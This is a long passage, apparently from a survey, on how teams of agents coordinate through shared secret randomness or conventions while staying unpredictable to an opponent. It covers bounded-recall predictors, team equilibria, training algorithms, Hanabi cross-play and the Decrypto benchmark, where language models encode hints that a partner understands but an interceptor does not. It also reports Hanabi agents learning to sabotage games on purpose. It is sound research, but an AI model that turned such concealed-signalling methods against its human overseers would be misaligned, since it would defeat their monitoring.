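If the members also have private coins, they can still use the rounds for which they lack a shared bit. In the two-option game with half a shared bit per round, they can follow a shared coin every second round and toss separate coins in the others, for an average of 3/8.

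### Predictors with short memories

A predictor may see every round but not remember them all. The simplest model of this is *bounded recall*, in which a player with recall k bases each choice only on the last k rounds. In the model Bavly and Peretz use, each player picks such a rule at random before the game and doesn't randomise again.

Peretz (2013), in *Correlation through bounded recall strategies*, asked when two players with limited recall can make their choices look like fresh draws from a shared random source to an observer whose recall is also limited. In the two-option game, two members who each remember k rounds can come close to repeating a cycle of 2k rounds in which they always match, with heads and tails in random order. An observer who remembers fewer than 2k rounds, even if that is more than either member remembers, never has the whole cycle in memory, so every match looks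 like a new coin toss.

Feder and colleagues showed that a context predictor with ever-growing memory eventually learns to predict any repeating pattern, but this observer's memory has a fixed length.

A predictor that takes part in the game is harder to fool than one that only observes, because it can use its own guesses to store information. The guesses are part of the history, so a pattern in them can record something about rounds the predictor will soon forget. However, the predictor can lose points when the pattern requires a bad guess. The team members can also see the pattern and might use it to coordinate better.

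Bavly and Peretz worked out how well the predictor can do with this method. Their theorem and the earlier results they describe give the following payoffs for the two-option game without a penalty. The two members have equal recall k, the predictor has recall m, and all the memories are long.

| Predictor's recall | What the team can secure |
|---|---|
| at most some fixed multiple of k | close to 1/2, if one member has enough duplicate options |
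| grows faster than in proportion to k, but slower than exponentially | about 1/4 |
| exceeds a certain exponential function of k | 0 |

A duplicate option has the same payoffs as an existing one but looks different in the record. Peretz proved that, however large the multiple, enough duplicates let a team do almost as well against such a predictor as it would with a shared secret. Duplicates presumably help because a member can pass on more information with each choice.

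In the last row, the predictor has a long enough memory to treat the members' rules like fixed lookup tables. The members generate no new randomness during the game, so what they have runs out and the predictor can learn what they will do next.

Between these extremes, the team's advantage falls slowly as the predictor's memory grows. The theorem caps the correlation between the members' choices at a level proportional to k/m. In the two-option game, the team can therefore average at most about 0.32 against a predictor with 100 times its recall, 0.27 with 1,000 times and 0.26 with 10,000 times.

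The members of a team needn't be equally capable. Neyman and Bavly (2014), in *Online Concealed Correlation and Bounded Rationality*, prove that strong players can coordinate the choices of weak ones without an opponent of intermediate strength noticing, even though the opponent sees every choice. Stronger players can use more complex strategies, as measured by recall or by the size of the simple machine needed to carry them out. A team facing a fairly capable predictor may therefore gain more from one very capable member than from making everyone slightly more capable.

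### Long games and shared formulas

These results describe long-run averages, so a team in a short game may fall well below them. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2019) studies how quickly a player with a leaky random source approaches the long-run value. It shows that errors in the converted bits shrink exponentially with block length, at a rate that depends on how far the source's secret randomness exceeds what the plan needs.

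Suppose the players toss fair coins, half the tosses leak, and they want a quarter of a secret bit per round. The Valizadeh and Gohari formula limits how far the probability of any event can be from its value under perfectly secret bits. The limit is about 12 percentage points with blocks of 20 rounds and 0.04 percentage points with blocks of 100. But with the longer blocks, the players must wait 100 rounds for their first usable bits, which is a tenth of a 1,000-round game.

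The guarantees are weaker for a team that keeps renewing its secret. In the 2017 proof, the bound on the error triples with each new block, because each secret comes partly from the one before. After ten more blocks, the bound is 59,049 times as large. The real error may grow much more slowly, but the proof works only if the team fixes the number of blocks first and then makes each block long enough to keep the final error small.

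The members also need identical records. In the odd-or-even example, a single mistake changes the answer. If the second member misreads 1% of the first member's choices and they extract each bit from ten rounds, the two will disagree on about 9% of the bits.

Most importantly, the members must use the same formula. The theorems assume that they agreed on it, and on the length of the blocks, before the game began. Agents that learn by trial and error may have no such agreement, and they can't easily reach one through small, rewarded steps, because a secret bit helps only when both members have extracted it and act on it. If the members invented unrelated formulas, they would get unrelated bits from the same record, and those bits would match half the time, as if each member had tossed a separate coin.

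## Training a team to coordinate without becoming predictable

A designer can give such agents the agreement they lack by training them together, letting them settle what each secret draw means, and then separating them for the game. To judge the result, the designer needs to know the most that any team could guarantee itself under the same rules, which depends on whether the members can share a draw.

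### Two equilibria for a team

In a *team-maxmin equilibrium*, the members randomize independently, choosing probabilities that maximize the team's expected payoff against an opponent who knows those probabilities and responds in the most harmful way. In the correlated version, the members randomly draw a joint plan before play and each carries out her part. The plan tells each member what to do in every situation she might meet, so it can cover a game with many moves. In the two-option matching game without a penalty, the team-maxmin equilibrium has a value of 1/4 and the correlated version has a value of 1/2.

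*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) compares both with a team that can talk throughout the game. In one example, a spy sees which of m options the opponent chose, and her partner must name it. The spy has no moves of her own, so she can't signal what she saw through her play. The team always succeeds if the two can talk during the game, but succeeds one time in m if they can only agree on a plan beforehand.

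When a member does have a public move, a shared secret can turn it into a private message. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one member sees a random bit and announces a bit of her own. Her partner and the opponent both hear the announcement and guess the original bit, and the team wins only if the partner is right and the opponent is wrong. Without a shared secret, the team can win at most a quarter of the time, because the opponent learns everything the partner learns. If the members secretly toss a coin beforehand to decide whether the announcement will be true or false, the partner always knows the bit while the opponent has to guess, so the team wins half the time.

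### Why separate policies fall short

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Designers often train the team members' policies together but have each member run its own policy alone during the game. Each member can then only randomize its actions separately from the others, however good the training was.

Suppose one member chooses heads with probability p and the other independently chooses heads with probability r. They mismatch with probability p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, which is zero only if p and r are both 0 or both 1. The only separate policies that always match are therefore "always heads" and "always tails", and a predictor can anticipate either one. The plan that secures 1/2 mixes these two conventions evenly, and no pair of separate policies can reproduce it.

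*Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2018) proves the general result that everything a team can achieve with a joint draw is a mixture of things it can achieve with separate policies. The members can therefore keep their separate policies, as long as a common draw determines which set of policies they use.

Another way to see the difficulty is to treat the team as one player who, when the second member moves, has forgotten what the first member saw and did. A player with perfect memory loses nothing by randomising separately at each move, but a forgetful one may need to choose a whole plan in advance.

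### The linear programme over joint plans

For a small game, a *linear programme* finds the best joint draw. This is a standard kind of optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums. Let x(p) be the probability of drawing joint plan p, and let u(p, q) be the team's average payoff when the opponent follows plan q. The programme finds probabilities that make v as large as possible, subject to

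Σₚ x(p) u(p, q) ≥ v for every opponent plan q.

The two-option matching game has four joint plans. When the predictor names heads, the team scores only by matching on tails, so v can't exceed the probability of that plan. The same limit applies to matching on heads when the predictor names tails, so the best draw gives each match a probability of one half.

The number of plans grows very quickly when a game has several moves. Researchers often use Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker with one card per player and a single round of betting. With three players and three cards, each player can face 12 situations and has two possible actions in each. Two players who team up against the third have 2²⁴ joint plans, almost 17 million, although many of them lead to the same play.

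The team needs very few of these plans. Celli and Gatti prove that it never has to use more joint plans than the opponent has sequences of moves, which in this game is 25. Their method, called *column generation*, builds up a list of useful plans:

1. Start with an opponent who chooses every action with equal probability.
2. Find the team's best joint plan against this opponent and add it to the list.
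3. Solve the game using only the listed plans, which gives a new strategy for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the best plan is already on the list.

The second step is the bottleneck because finding the best joint plan is hard even against a fixed opponent. The method could handle random three-player games with more than 2,000 possible endings within an hour.

Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Connecting Optimal Ex-Ante Collusion in Teams to Extensive-Form Correlation*, later found that a team can often get the best possible payoff by choosing at random among a few well-chosen combinations of policies. They used this to build a column-generation method about a thousand times as fast as the best earlier one. Having few combinations does not make the team easier to predict, as long as the one it draws stays secret.

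The random games also suggest that teams often lose less from limited communication than the theoretical worst case. In a game with 2,048 possible endings, a team that can talk throughout could earn up to 45 times as much as one that can only plan beforehand. The average ratio in Celli and Gatti's experiments was below 2. However, this average is a poor guide to matching games, because random payoffs rarely make success depend on an exact match.

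### Fictitious Team-Play

*Fictitious Team-Play*, the algorithm that Farina and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends fictitious play, the rule of best-responding to past frequencies, to a team. It works as if the team began by choosing a complete plan for one member, out of the opponent's sight. The other member then plays with full knowledge of that plan, which removes the memory problem. Each round of training has three steps:

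1. The team finds its best response to the opponent's average strategy so far. This consists of a plan for the first member and a reply by the second.
2. The team updates its record of how often it has used each plan and of the second member's average reply to it.
3. The opponent finds its best response to the team's average strategy and updates its own average.

After training, the members randomly draw one of the first member's plans, using the recorded frequencies as probabilities, and the second member plays her average reply to that plan. The averages converge to the correlated equilibrium.

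In the two-option matching game, the team might begin with heads. Once the predictor learns to name heads, both members switch to tails, and the predictor then learns to name tails. A predictor with a memory could anticipate this sequence, but the team uses it only in training. In the real game, the team makes a new secret draw from its average play in training, which settles at half heads and half tails.

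Farina and colleagues compared the algorithm with Celli and Gatti's column generation on Kuhn poker and on Leduc poker, a slightly larger game with two rounds of betting. Accuracy here means the most either side could still gain by changing its strategy, divided by the gap between the team's best and worst payoffs.

| Game | Fictitious Team-Play, to 1% | To 0.5% | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|
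| Kuhn poker, 5 ranks | 4 min | 9 min | 2 min |
| Kuhn poker, 7 ranks | 7 min | 24 min | 2 h 50 min |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks | 1 h 35 min | over 24 h | ran out of memory |

Fictitious Team-Play finds a rough answer quickly but takes much longer to reach a precise one. The resulting teams won or broke even on average when the opponent moved first or second. When the opponent moved last, they lost slightly in five of the seven games.

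### Learning what a signal means

Both methods need a full description of the game. *Signal-mediated strategies*, which Cacciamani and colleagues proposed, learn from recorded play instead. Before each game, the members see a common signal that the opponent can't see, and each member's policy depends on it. At first the signals have no meaning, so the team has to learn one:

1. The members play practice games under relaxed rules that let them see each other's actions. This makes it easy to coordinate, so the records contain well-coordinated play.
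2. The program removes from these records anything a member would not see in the real game.
3. Each member gets a neural network whose inputs are her observation and the signal, and whose outputs are the probabilities of her actions.
4. The program adjusts the networks, and the probability of each signal, until the team's joint choices resemble those in the records.

If μ(k) is the probability of signal k, the trained team chooses the pair of actions a and b with probability

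Σₖ μ(k) π₁(a | k) π₂(b | k),

where π₁ and π₂ are the members' policies. Suppose the records contain many matches on heads and many on tails but no mismatches. Networks that ignored the signal would have to produce mismatches as well, so training pushes both networks to use it. Which signal comes to mean heads is arbitrary, but it comes to mean the same to both members. In the second half of training, a growing penalty on randomness pushes each member towards one definite action per signal.

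The researchers tested the method on two kinds of game. In the coordination games, both team members had to match the opponent's choice without seeing it. A match on left earned 100 and a match on right earned 50, so an even split between signals was no longer the best plan. In the patrolling game, two guards started at the centre of a grid with four sites and had three steps to reach one. The team scored 1 if both guards were at the site the opponent attacked and −1 otherwise.

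The table shows the best possible average payoffs, calculated from these rules for the one-move coordination game and for guards who can't see each other on the way.

| | Without a shared signal | With a shared signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordination game** | 17.2 | 33.3 |
| **Patrolling game** | −0.875 | −0.5 |

To get 33.3 in the coordination game, the members must both go left a third of the time and right two-thirds of the time.

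Two of the three baselines, neural fictitious self-play and QMIX, were established learning algorithms without a shared signal. Neural fictitious self-play trains networks by *self-play*, in which the program controls all the players and they learn from playing each other. QMIX learns a value for the team's joint action and splits it into a value for each member. The third baseline, SIC-MADDPG, gives the members a common signal and rewards them for using it.

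Cacciamani and colleagues plotted the payoffs as learning curves, averaged over ten runs. In the coordination games, all three baselines fell well short of the correlated equilibrium. Signal-mediated strategies came close to it when the practice games used neural fictitious self-play. Their *exploitability*, which is how far the team's payoff falls below the secured payoff against a best-responding opponent, fell towards zero. When the practice games used QMIX, the results were less stable and the team was more exploitable. In the patrolling game, the method reached the optimal reward, and both guards went to the same site on each of the four signals.

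The failure of SIC-MADDPG shows that team members can share a signal and still not learn to use it well. The researchers suspect that rewards in these games are too rare for methods that improve a policy in small steps.

### A missing signal and a leaked signal

A team can score badly against a predictor because its members share no signal, or because the predictor has worked out the signal they share. Cacciamani and colleagues tested only the first problem. Their team members received a newly drawn signal before every game, so earlier games revealed nothing about the next signal, and no opponent tried to infer the signal from repeated play.

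A signal that lasts for several rounds is much less safe. Suppose a team's members draw heads or tails once and follow the result for r rounds of the two-option matching game, against a predictor who sees their choices. They average 1/2 in the first round and 0 afterwards, which is 1/(2r) per round. With two rounds per signal, they do no better than a team whose members toss separate coins, and with ten rounds they average only 0.05.

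The members could use each signal to select a sequence of choices, but a signal with five possible values carries at most 2.3 bits, enough for two unpredictable rounds. After that, the members need a new draw or secret bits generated during play.

The match rate helps distinguish the two failures. In the two-option game, members who mix well without a shared signal match only about half the time, while members whose signal has leaked match nearly every time but score almost nothing. More joint training may help a team that has never learned to use a common signal, but it can't protect a team whose opponent already knows the signal.

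A test of exploitability can also miss a leak if the best-responding opponent sees only the current game, because it can't detect a signal that repeats from one game to the next. To find such leaks, a tester has to train an opponent on the record of earlier games and check whether it does better than one without the record.

### Which team problems are hard

For a team that can talk throughout the game, Celli and Gatti find the best strategy in *polynomial time*, meaning the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size. If the members can only draw a joint plan beforehand, the problem is *NP-hard* even for a team of two, meaning no polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P = NP.

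The difficulty comes from private information. Cacciamani and colleagues prove that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if team members learn the same things during the game, apart from each other's moves. The matching game with a predictor meets this condition, but poker doesn't because each member holds cards that her partner can't see.

In a game with a single simultaneous move, if teammates share a signal, a linear programme of the same size as the payoff table can find the best way for them to randomise jointly. Without a shared signal, finding the team-maxmin equilibrium of such a game is NP-hard, and so is approximating its value closely. According to Carminati and colleagues, if the opponent is also a team, finding an equilibrium is harder still, with or without a shared signal.

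An ordinary Nash equilibrium is much easier to find. *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) extends a polynomial-time method for finding one to teams that face several independent opponents. Each team member repeatedly adjusts her probabilities against the opponents' best responses.

However, such an equilibrium can be worthless to a team. If both members start at heads in the two-option matching game, the method immediately stops at the familiar deadlock, where the payoff is zero.

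### Compact plans for larger games

Since poker and many similar games are hard to solve in the worst case, recent work looks for representations that stay small when team members have little private information. Carminati and colleagues imagine a coordinator who watches the poker game but can't see anyone's cards. Before a team member moves, the coordinator tells her what to do with each card she might hold, such as "bet with a king, otherwise check". She follows the part that applies to her card. If she bets, the coordinator learns that she has a king and can plan the next instruction accordingly.

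The team doesn't need an actual coordinator, because the members can draw the coordinator's strategy at random before the game, and each can then work out her own instructions from it.

The coordinator never forgets anything, so standard methods for two-player games apply, but the many possible histories of instructions make the game much larger. In three-player Kuhn poker with eight ranks, the original game has 8,401 positions and the coordinator's version has 618 million. Many histories leave the coordinator with the same beliefs about the cards, so Carminati and colleagues merge them into one point. The resulting network, the *team belief DAG*, has about 1.8 million points for this team.

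In a game with N positions and at most b actions per move, the network has at most N(b + 1)^(k+1) connections for each side, where k measures how much the team members' information differs. The next table compares the total time to build the network and solve it to an error of 0.0001 with the time a later version of column generation takes to reach the same error.

| Three-player game | Positions | k | Team belief DAG | Column generation |
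|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks | 1,299,005 | 4 | 43 s | over 6 h |
| Liar's dice, 4-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 2 min 31 s | 3 h 19 min |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 98,606 | 10 | 21 s | 28 min |
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | ran out of memory | 1.4 s |

The new method performs much better when team members know nearly the same things, even in games with over a million positions. Column generation performs better in the small games with many possible private cards.

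### Members with unequal payoffs

All these methods assume that the members want exactly the same thing. Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, shows what can go wrong otherwise. In the main example, the opponent has one action that is always best, and the two members then face a game of chicken:

| | Dare | Give way |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
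| **Give way** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Telling both members to give way would maximize the team's total, at 12. But each member would earn 7 instead of 6 by daring while the other gives way, and if both dare, they get nothing.

In a *co-opetition equilibrium*, a mediator draws a joint plan for the team and tells each member only her own part. No member wants to abandon the plan, and the opponent best-responds to it. In the best such plan, both members give way half the time, and each dares alone a quarter of the time. A member who hears "give way" knows that her partner heard the same with probability 2/3, so her expected payoff is 14/3 whether she obeys or dares. The team's total payoff averages 10.5, compared with about 9.3 in the best equilibrium in which the members randomize independently.

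The plan would fail if both members saw the whole draw, because each would dare whenever it knew the other would give way. A team whose members have conflicting interests may therefore have to hide information from them as well as from the opponent.

Finding any co-opetition equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, and finding the best one for the team is NP-hard. Zhang also identifies an easy case. A linear programme finds the best equilibrium if the game is one of pure conflict with the opponent and the members' gains and losses from deviating are always proportional to the team's. A fixed 60–40 split of every prize keeps them proportional, but a bonus that goes to only one member, and only for matching on one particular option, does not.

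### Opponents with hidden information

A team can also become predictable by relying on fixed beliefs about its opponent. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) studies a game of capture the flag in which the Blue team searches for a flag and the Red team knows where it is. Suppose Blue has time to search only one side and believes the flag is on the right with probability 0.6. Going right is best if the belief is correct, but an opponent who can choose the hiding place will put the flag on the left, and Blue will never find it. If Blue instead chooses a side with a secret coin toss, it finds the flag half the time wherever the flag is.

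In larger games, a team that prepares for the worst possible payoff may plan everything around one hiding place that is almost impossible to reach. Aggarwal and How instead minimise regret, here the difference between what the team earns and what it would have earned had it known the flag's location. An almost unreachable flag causes little regret, because knowing its location would hardly have helped.

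They also let the team keep some of its original beliefs. Suppose there are five hiding places with probabilities of 35, 35, 15, 12 and 3%, and the designer treats anything up to 12% as rare. The opponent can then use any of the first three places as often as it likes, even every time, but can use each of the last two at most 12% of the time. The team minimises its largest average regret over all the patterns this rule allows.

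To train such a team, the algorithm keeps a growing collection of policies for both sides. It approximately solves a small game between these policies, uses reinforcement learning to find a strong new response for each side, and adds these responses to the collection. In tests on capture-the-flag games, the resulting teams had substantially better worst-case performance across the hidden locations than teams trained for the original probabilities.

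## Coordinating with an unfamiliar partner while an opponent listens

An agent that has never trained with its partner can rely only on what a stranger would understand, and an opponent may understand it too. Most research on unfamiliar partners doesn't include an opponent, so it can't show whether such partners would reveal their intentions to one by coordinating.

### Why self-play produces private conventions

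Agents trained in self-play learn to play with partners from their own training run. To test them with other partners, researchers use *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual measure. Let J(i, j) be the average score when the first player from run i plays with the second player from run j. The self-play score is the average of J(i, i) over all runs, and the cross-play score is the average of J(i, j) over all pairs of different runs. A large gap between the two scores shows that the agents depend on conventions from their own training.

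The usual test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player sees her partner's cards but not her own. The players try to build five stacks, one per colour, by playing cards numbered 1 to 5 in order, for a maximum score of 25. A player can spend a hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or number in her partner's hand. The game ends if the players play three cards that don't fit on any stack.

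*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) explains how a private convention arises. Suppose that, by chance, an untrained agent often takes some action X when its partner holds a playable card. Playing a card after X then tends to earn a reward, which strengthens both agents' habits until X means "play". The meaning is arbitrary, so another training run will probably attach it to a different action.

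*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives an example of the confusion that follows. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card". A separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

Such arbitrariness is a defect in a purely cooperative game, but it could be useful against an opponent. Like an unfamiliar partner, the opponent doesn't know the code, at least until it has seen the code in use.

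### Training with a relabelled partner

The Other-Play algorithm prepares an agent for a partner who has broken every tie differently. Let Φ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two colours throughout Hanabi. Self-play looks for policies π₁ and π₂ that maximise J(π₁, π₂), the team's average score. Other-Play maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ.

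In training, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes that Hanabi's five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways. A rule like "a red hint means discard" stops working when the partner may see red as blue.

In a game with ten levers, two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers look alike and are each worth 1 point, while the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1, but when paired with self-play agents from a separate training run, they rarely choose the same lever and average only 0.11. Other-Play agents choose the tenth lever and score 0.9 with any partner trained in the same way.

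A predictor would reverse this advice. The tenth lever is the only one that strangers can single out, so the predictor names it and the pair scores nothing, if foreseen matches score zero with no further penalty. If both players use the same rule and can't tell the other nine levers apart, their best option is to pick among those nine at random, which guarantees an expected score of 8/81, or about 0.10. If a second lever also stood out, for instance by paying 0.8, each player could toss a coin between the two distinctive levers, as with "a" and "b" in the alphabet game, and the pair would be guaranteed an expected score of 0.2.

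The Hanabi experiments added Other-Play to a strong self-play algorithm, with and without an extra task of predicting whether the agent's own cards were playable. Each method produced twelve agents with different networks or random seeds.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
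| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play thus greatly improved cross-play while barely reducing self-play performance. The card-prediction task alone helped slightly more, probably because it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards instead of on codes. Other-Play only shuffles the colours, so agents could still agree on some codes, such as a hint of any colour meaning "play your fifth card".

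Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In 20 comparisons on the same deck, Other-Play did better in 15 and tied in two. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a high score with such agents does not reliably predict a high score with people.

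It may be a better guide to success with other developers' agents. Wolski and colleagues used Yokai, a newer cooperative test environment, to train 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in their networks and other programming details. They kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

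This means strangers can coordinate without sharing any code. It also suggests that a team can't protect itself just by keeping its code secret, because an opponent who knows the algorithm and the game could train its own agents and use them to study the team's likely conventions.

### Training partners with incompatible conventions

An agent may also do well in cross-play only because its test partners all play alike. A proper test needs partners that play well but follow different conventions. To create such partners, Cui and colleagues train a new agent to be incompatible with an existing agent, which they call the *repulser*.

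The simple way is to reward the new agent for scoring well with itself and badly with the repulser. In Hanabi, this teaches it to recognise when its partner is not a copy of itself and then ruin the game. When paired with their repulsers, agents trained this way deliberately played between 1.1 and 2.4 cards per game that they knew were unplayable.

The researchers' own method, *ADVERSITY*, prevents this by judging each action in an imagined continuation of the game:

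1. With probability λ, the program pretends that the repulser made all the moves so far. It draws hidden cards that would fit those moves, lets the repulser respond to the new agent's action, and reverses the sign of the reward.
2. Otherwise, the program pretends that the partner is the new agent. It draws hidden cards that would fit the moves if an earlier version of the new agent had made them, and keeps the normal reward.
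3. The program adjusts the new agent accordingly and continues the real game.

Because the imagined partner can change at every turn, the agent can't identify it and sabotage only some games. The first version interprets past moves as random, so it learns from a hint only what the rules guarantee, such as which cards are red. This technique, *off-belief learning*, prevents arbitrary codes from forming. Training then proceeds through seven versions as λ falls from 0.25 to zero.

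The researchers tested both methods with four repulsers. Rank Bot prefers hints about numbers, Color Bot prefers hints about colours, Clone Bot imitates people, and the fourth was trained with off-belief learning. All the new agents scored about 24 in self-play. The table shows their scores with other partners.

| Repulser | Simple method: with repulser | Simple method: with another run | ADVERSITY: with repulser | ADVERSITY: with another run |
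|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 24.1 |
| Color Bot | 0.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| Clone Bot | 0.0 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 21.4 |
| Off-belief learner | 0.0 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 8.3 |

ADVERSITY agents sabotaged their repulsers at most 0.1 times per game, about as often as an ordinary agent makes a mistake or a risky bet. They failed with Rank Bot because they used colours to point out playable cards, whereas Rank Bot uses numbers.

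Despite its name, adversarial diversity involves no opponent, and the repulser is only a partner that the new agent learns to differ from. A team could still use the method to find conventions that an opponent familiar with Rank Bot would misread. But separate runs score 24.1 when paired with each other, so anyone who runs the same method against Rank Bot gets almost the same convention, including an opponent who guesses what the team has done.

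### Probing what a partner can do

Some partners know several conventions and will switch if someone takes the lead. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) point out that most training methods produce followers, which adopt whatever convention their partner seems to prefer, even when both could do better with another. In an earlier workshop version, Sriraman and colleagues compare the problem to two strangers trying out languages to find the one they share and speak best.

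ConventionPlay trains an agent in four steps:

1. Train a population of agents separately in self-play, so that each one follows a fixed convention.
2. Pair them all with each other and sort them into groups that score alike with the same partners. Treat each group as one convention.
3. Train adaptive partners, each with agents from at least two groups but never all of them.
4. Train the final agent with both the fixed and the adaptive partners.

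The final agent isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it must find out by trying a better convention and watching the response. The pair gains if the partner follows; otherwise the agent accepts the partner's convention.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the method in three cooperative games. In the first, two players have 20 rounds to match on one of eight actions, and each sees the other's last three choices. In the second, they move across a plane to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, they take turns applying tools to build an object in one of five ways. The table shows the score with each partner, as a percentage of the best achievable, when every convention has a different value. ConventionPlay's results use *spectral clustering*, which was the better of its two ways of grouping agents in most tests. The table compares them with the best of seven alternatives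 in each case.

| | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best alternative | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 86% | 95% | 81% | 64% |
| Landmarks | 97% | 88% | 91% | 75% |
| Task-Relay | 63% | 61% | 67% | 18% |

Probing slowed ConventionPlay in the matching game. With a partner committed to the worst convention, it tried for three to six rounds to move the partner to a better one, while most other methods adopted the partner's convention within one to three. ConventionPlay's large advantage in Task-Relay comes from breaking a deadlock in which two followers each wait for the other to begin. With hand-written adaptive partners, ConventionPlay kept a clear lead in Task-Relay and the landmark game but led by only 51% to 49% in the matching game.

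An opponent could listen to the probes too. Once the pair in the matching game settles on an action, it repeats that action to the end, so an opponent using even the simple last-action predictor would anticipate every match except perhaps the first. To avoid this, the partners would have to find two conventions they both know and keep mixing between them, which ConventionPlay doesn't train them to do.

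### Decrypto: clear to a partner, obscure to an opponent

None of the tests of Other-Play, ADVERSITY and ConventionPlay contains an opponent. The word game Decrypto does. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, adapted it from a board game. Alice, the encoder, and Bob, the decoder, play as a team against Eve, the interceptor. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, which stay the same throughout the game. Each turn has four steps:

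1. Alice draws a secret code of three different digits from 1 to 4. No code occurs twice in a game.
2. She gives three public hints, one for the keyword behind each digit, in the order of the code.
3. Bob and Eve guess the code independently.
4. Everyone learns the code and both guesses, and the hints go into a public *hint history* under their digits.

A wrong guess by Bob is a miscommunication, and a right guess by Eve is an interception. Eve wins after two miscommunications or two interceptions. Alice and Bob win if they complete eight turns before then. Hints must refer to a keyword's meaning, not its spelling or sound.

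Suppose the keywords are "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane", and the code is 2-3-4. Alice could say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". On the first turn, Eve can only pick one of the 24 possible codes at random. But once the history lists "lightning" and "Zeus" under digit 3, she can connect any hint about storms with that digit without working out "thunder". Each code uses three of the four keywords, so after four turns she has an average of three hints per keyword.

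Each use of the secret keywords that Alice and Bob share therefore reveals more about them, as when a team reuses a signal in the matching game. Alice has some control over how fast this happens. For the code 4-1-3, Lupu and colleagues suggest the hints "two", "clone" and "AC/DC". A plane has two dimensions, users can "clone" or "star" a project on the software site GitHub, and AC/DC recorded the song "Thunderstruck". Bob needs the right background knowledge to understand these hints, which are safest when Eve lacks it.

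Lupu and colleagues count miscommunications and interceptions separately, since miscommunications suggest that hints are too obscure and interceptions suggest that they are too obvious. They also report the average number of turns, which reflects both failures. Win rates provide little information about weak teams, because teams of language models lost almost every game.

Bob can do better by considering why Alice avoided other hints. The researchers express this in a formula. For given hints, the probability Bob should give to a code m is proportional to

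L(m)^(λβ) × (1 − E(m))^(λε).

Here L(m) is how well the hints fit m if taken literally, and E(m) is the probability that Eve would guess m from them. The weights β and ε measure how harmful a miscommunication and an interception would be, and λ measures how carefully Alice chooses. Suppose two codes fit equally well, all the weights are 1, and Eve would guess the first code half the time and the second only 10% of the time. Bob should then favour the second by 0.9 to 0.5, giving it a probability of about 64%, because Alice would have been less likely to give those hints for the code Eve could guess more easily. In the last turn, if Eve has no interceptions yet, ε is zero and Alice can make her hints as plain as she likes.

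### How obscure should a hint be?

To measure this trade-off, Lupu and colleagues built players that use *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Alice chooses each hint at random from the K nouns closest to the keyword, leaving out any closer to another keyword. Bob matches each hint to the closest keyword. Eve averages the earlier hints under each digit and looks for the best overall fit.

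If Alice and Bob share an embedding, Bob is always right, whatever K is. With a low K, the hints are close associations that almost any partner understands, but Eve often intercepts them. With a high K, the associations are so remote that Eve has trouble intercepting the hints, and teams that share an embedding become very strong.

When K was above 128, most games between partners with different word embeddings ended in miscommunication. For the keyword "fire", for example, the 50th closest noun in GloVe is "oil", but in Word2Vec "oil" isn't among the closest 1,000 words. This is the same gap between self-play and cross-play, except that here the private convention also helps by keeping the opponent from understanding. The other tests used K = 16, where partners with different embeddings still understand each other fairly well.

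The language models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier, did no better when paired with copies of themselves than with other models. Teams of language models did worse than the embedding teams, and Eve won the vast majority of their games. Lupu and colleagues also tried 625 combinations of prompts on two Llama models, but the choice of prompts had little effect on how long the games lasted.

### Ten games with people

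The human evidence comes from ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. The people won four, with 11 miscommunications and 12 interceptions in total. Lupu and colleagues then replayed the recorded hints with other programs as Eve, and separately with other programs as Bob. The table gives averages over three runs for the ten games.

| Program | As Eve: interceptions | As Eve: human team's wins | As Bob: miscommunications | As Bob: team's wins |
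|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 14.0 | 20% | 12.7 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.0 | 20% | 18.7 | 7% |
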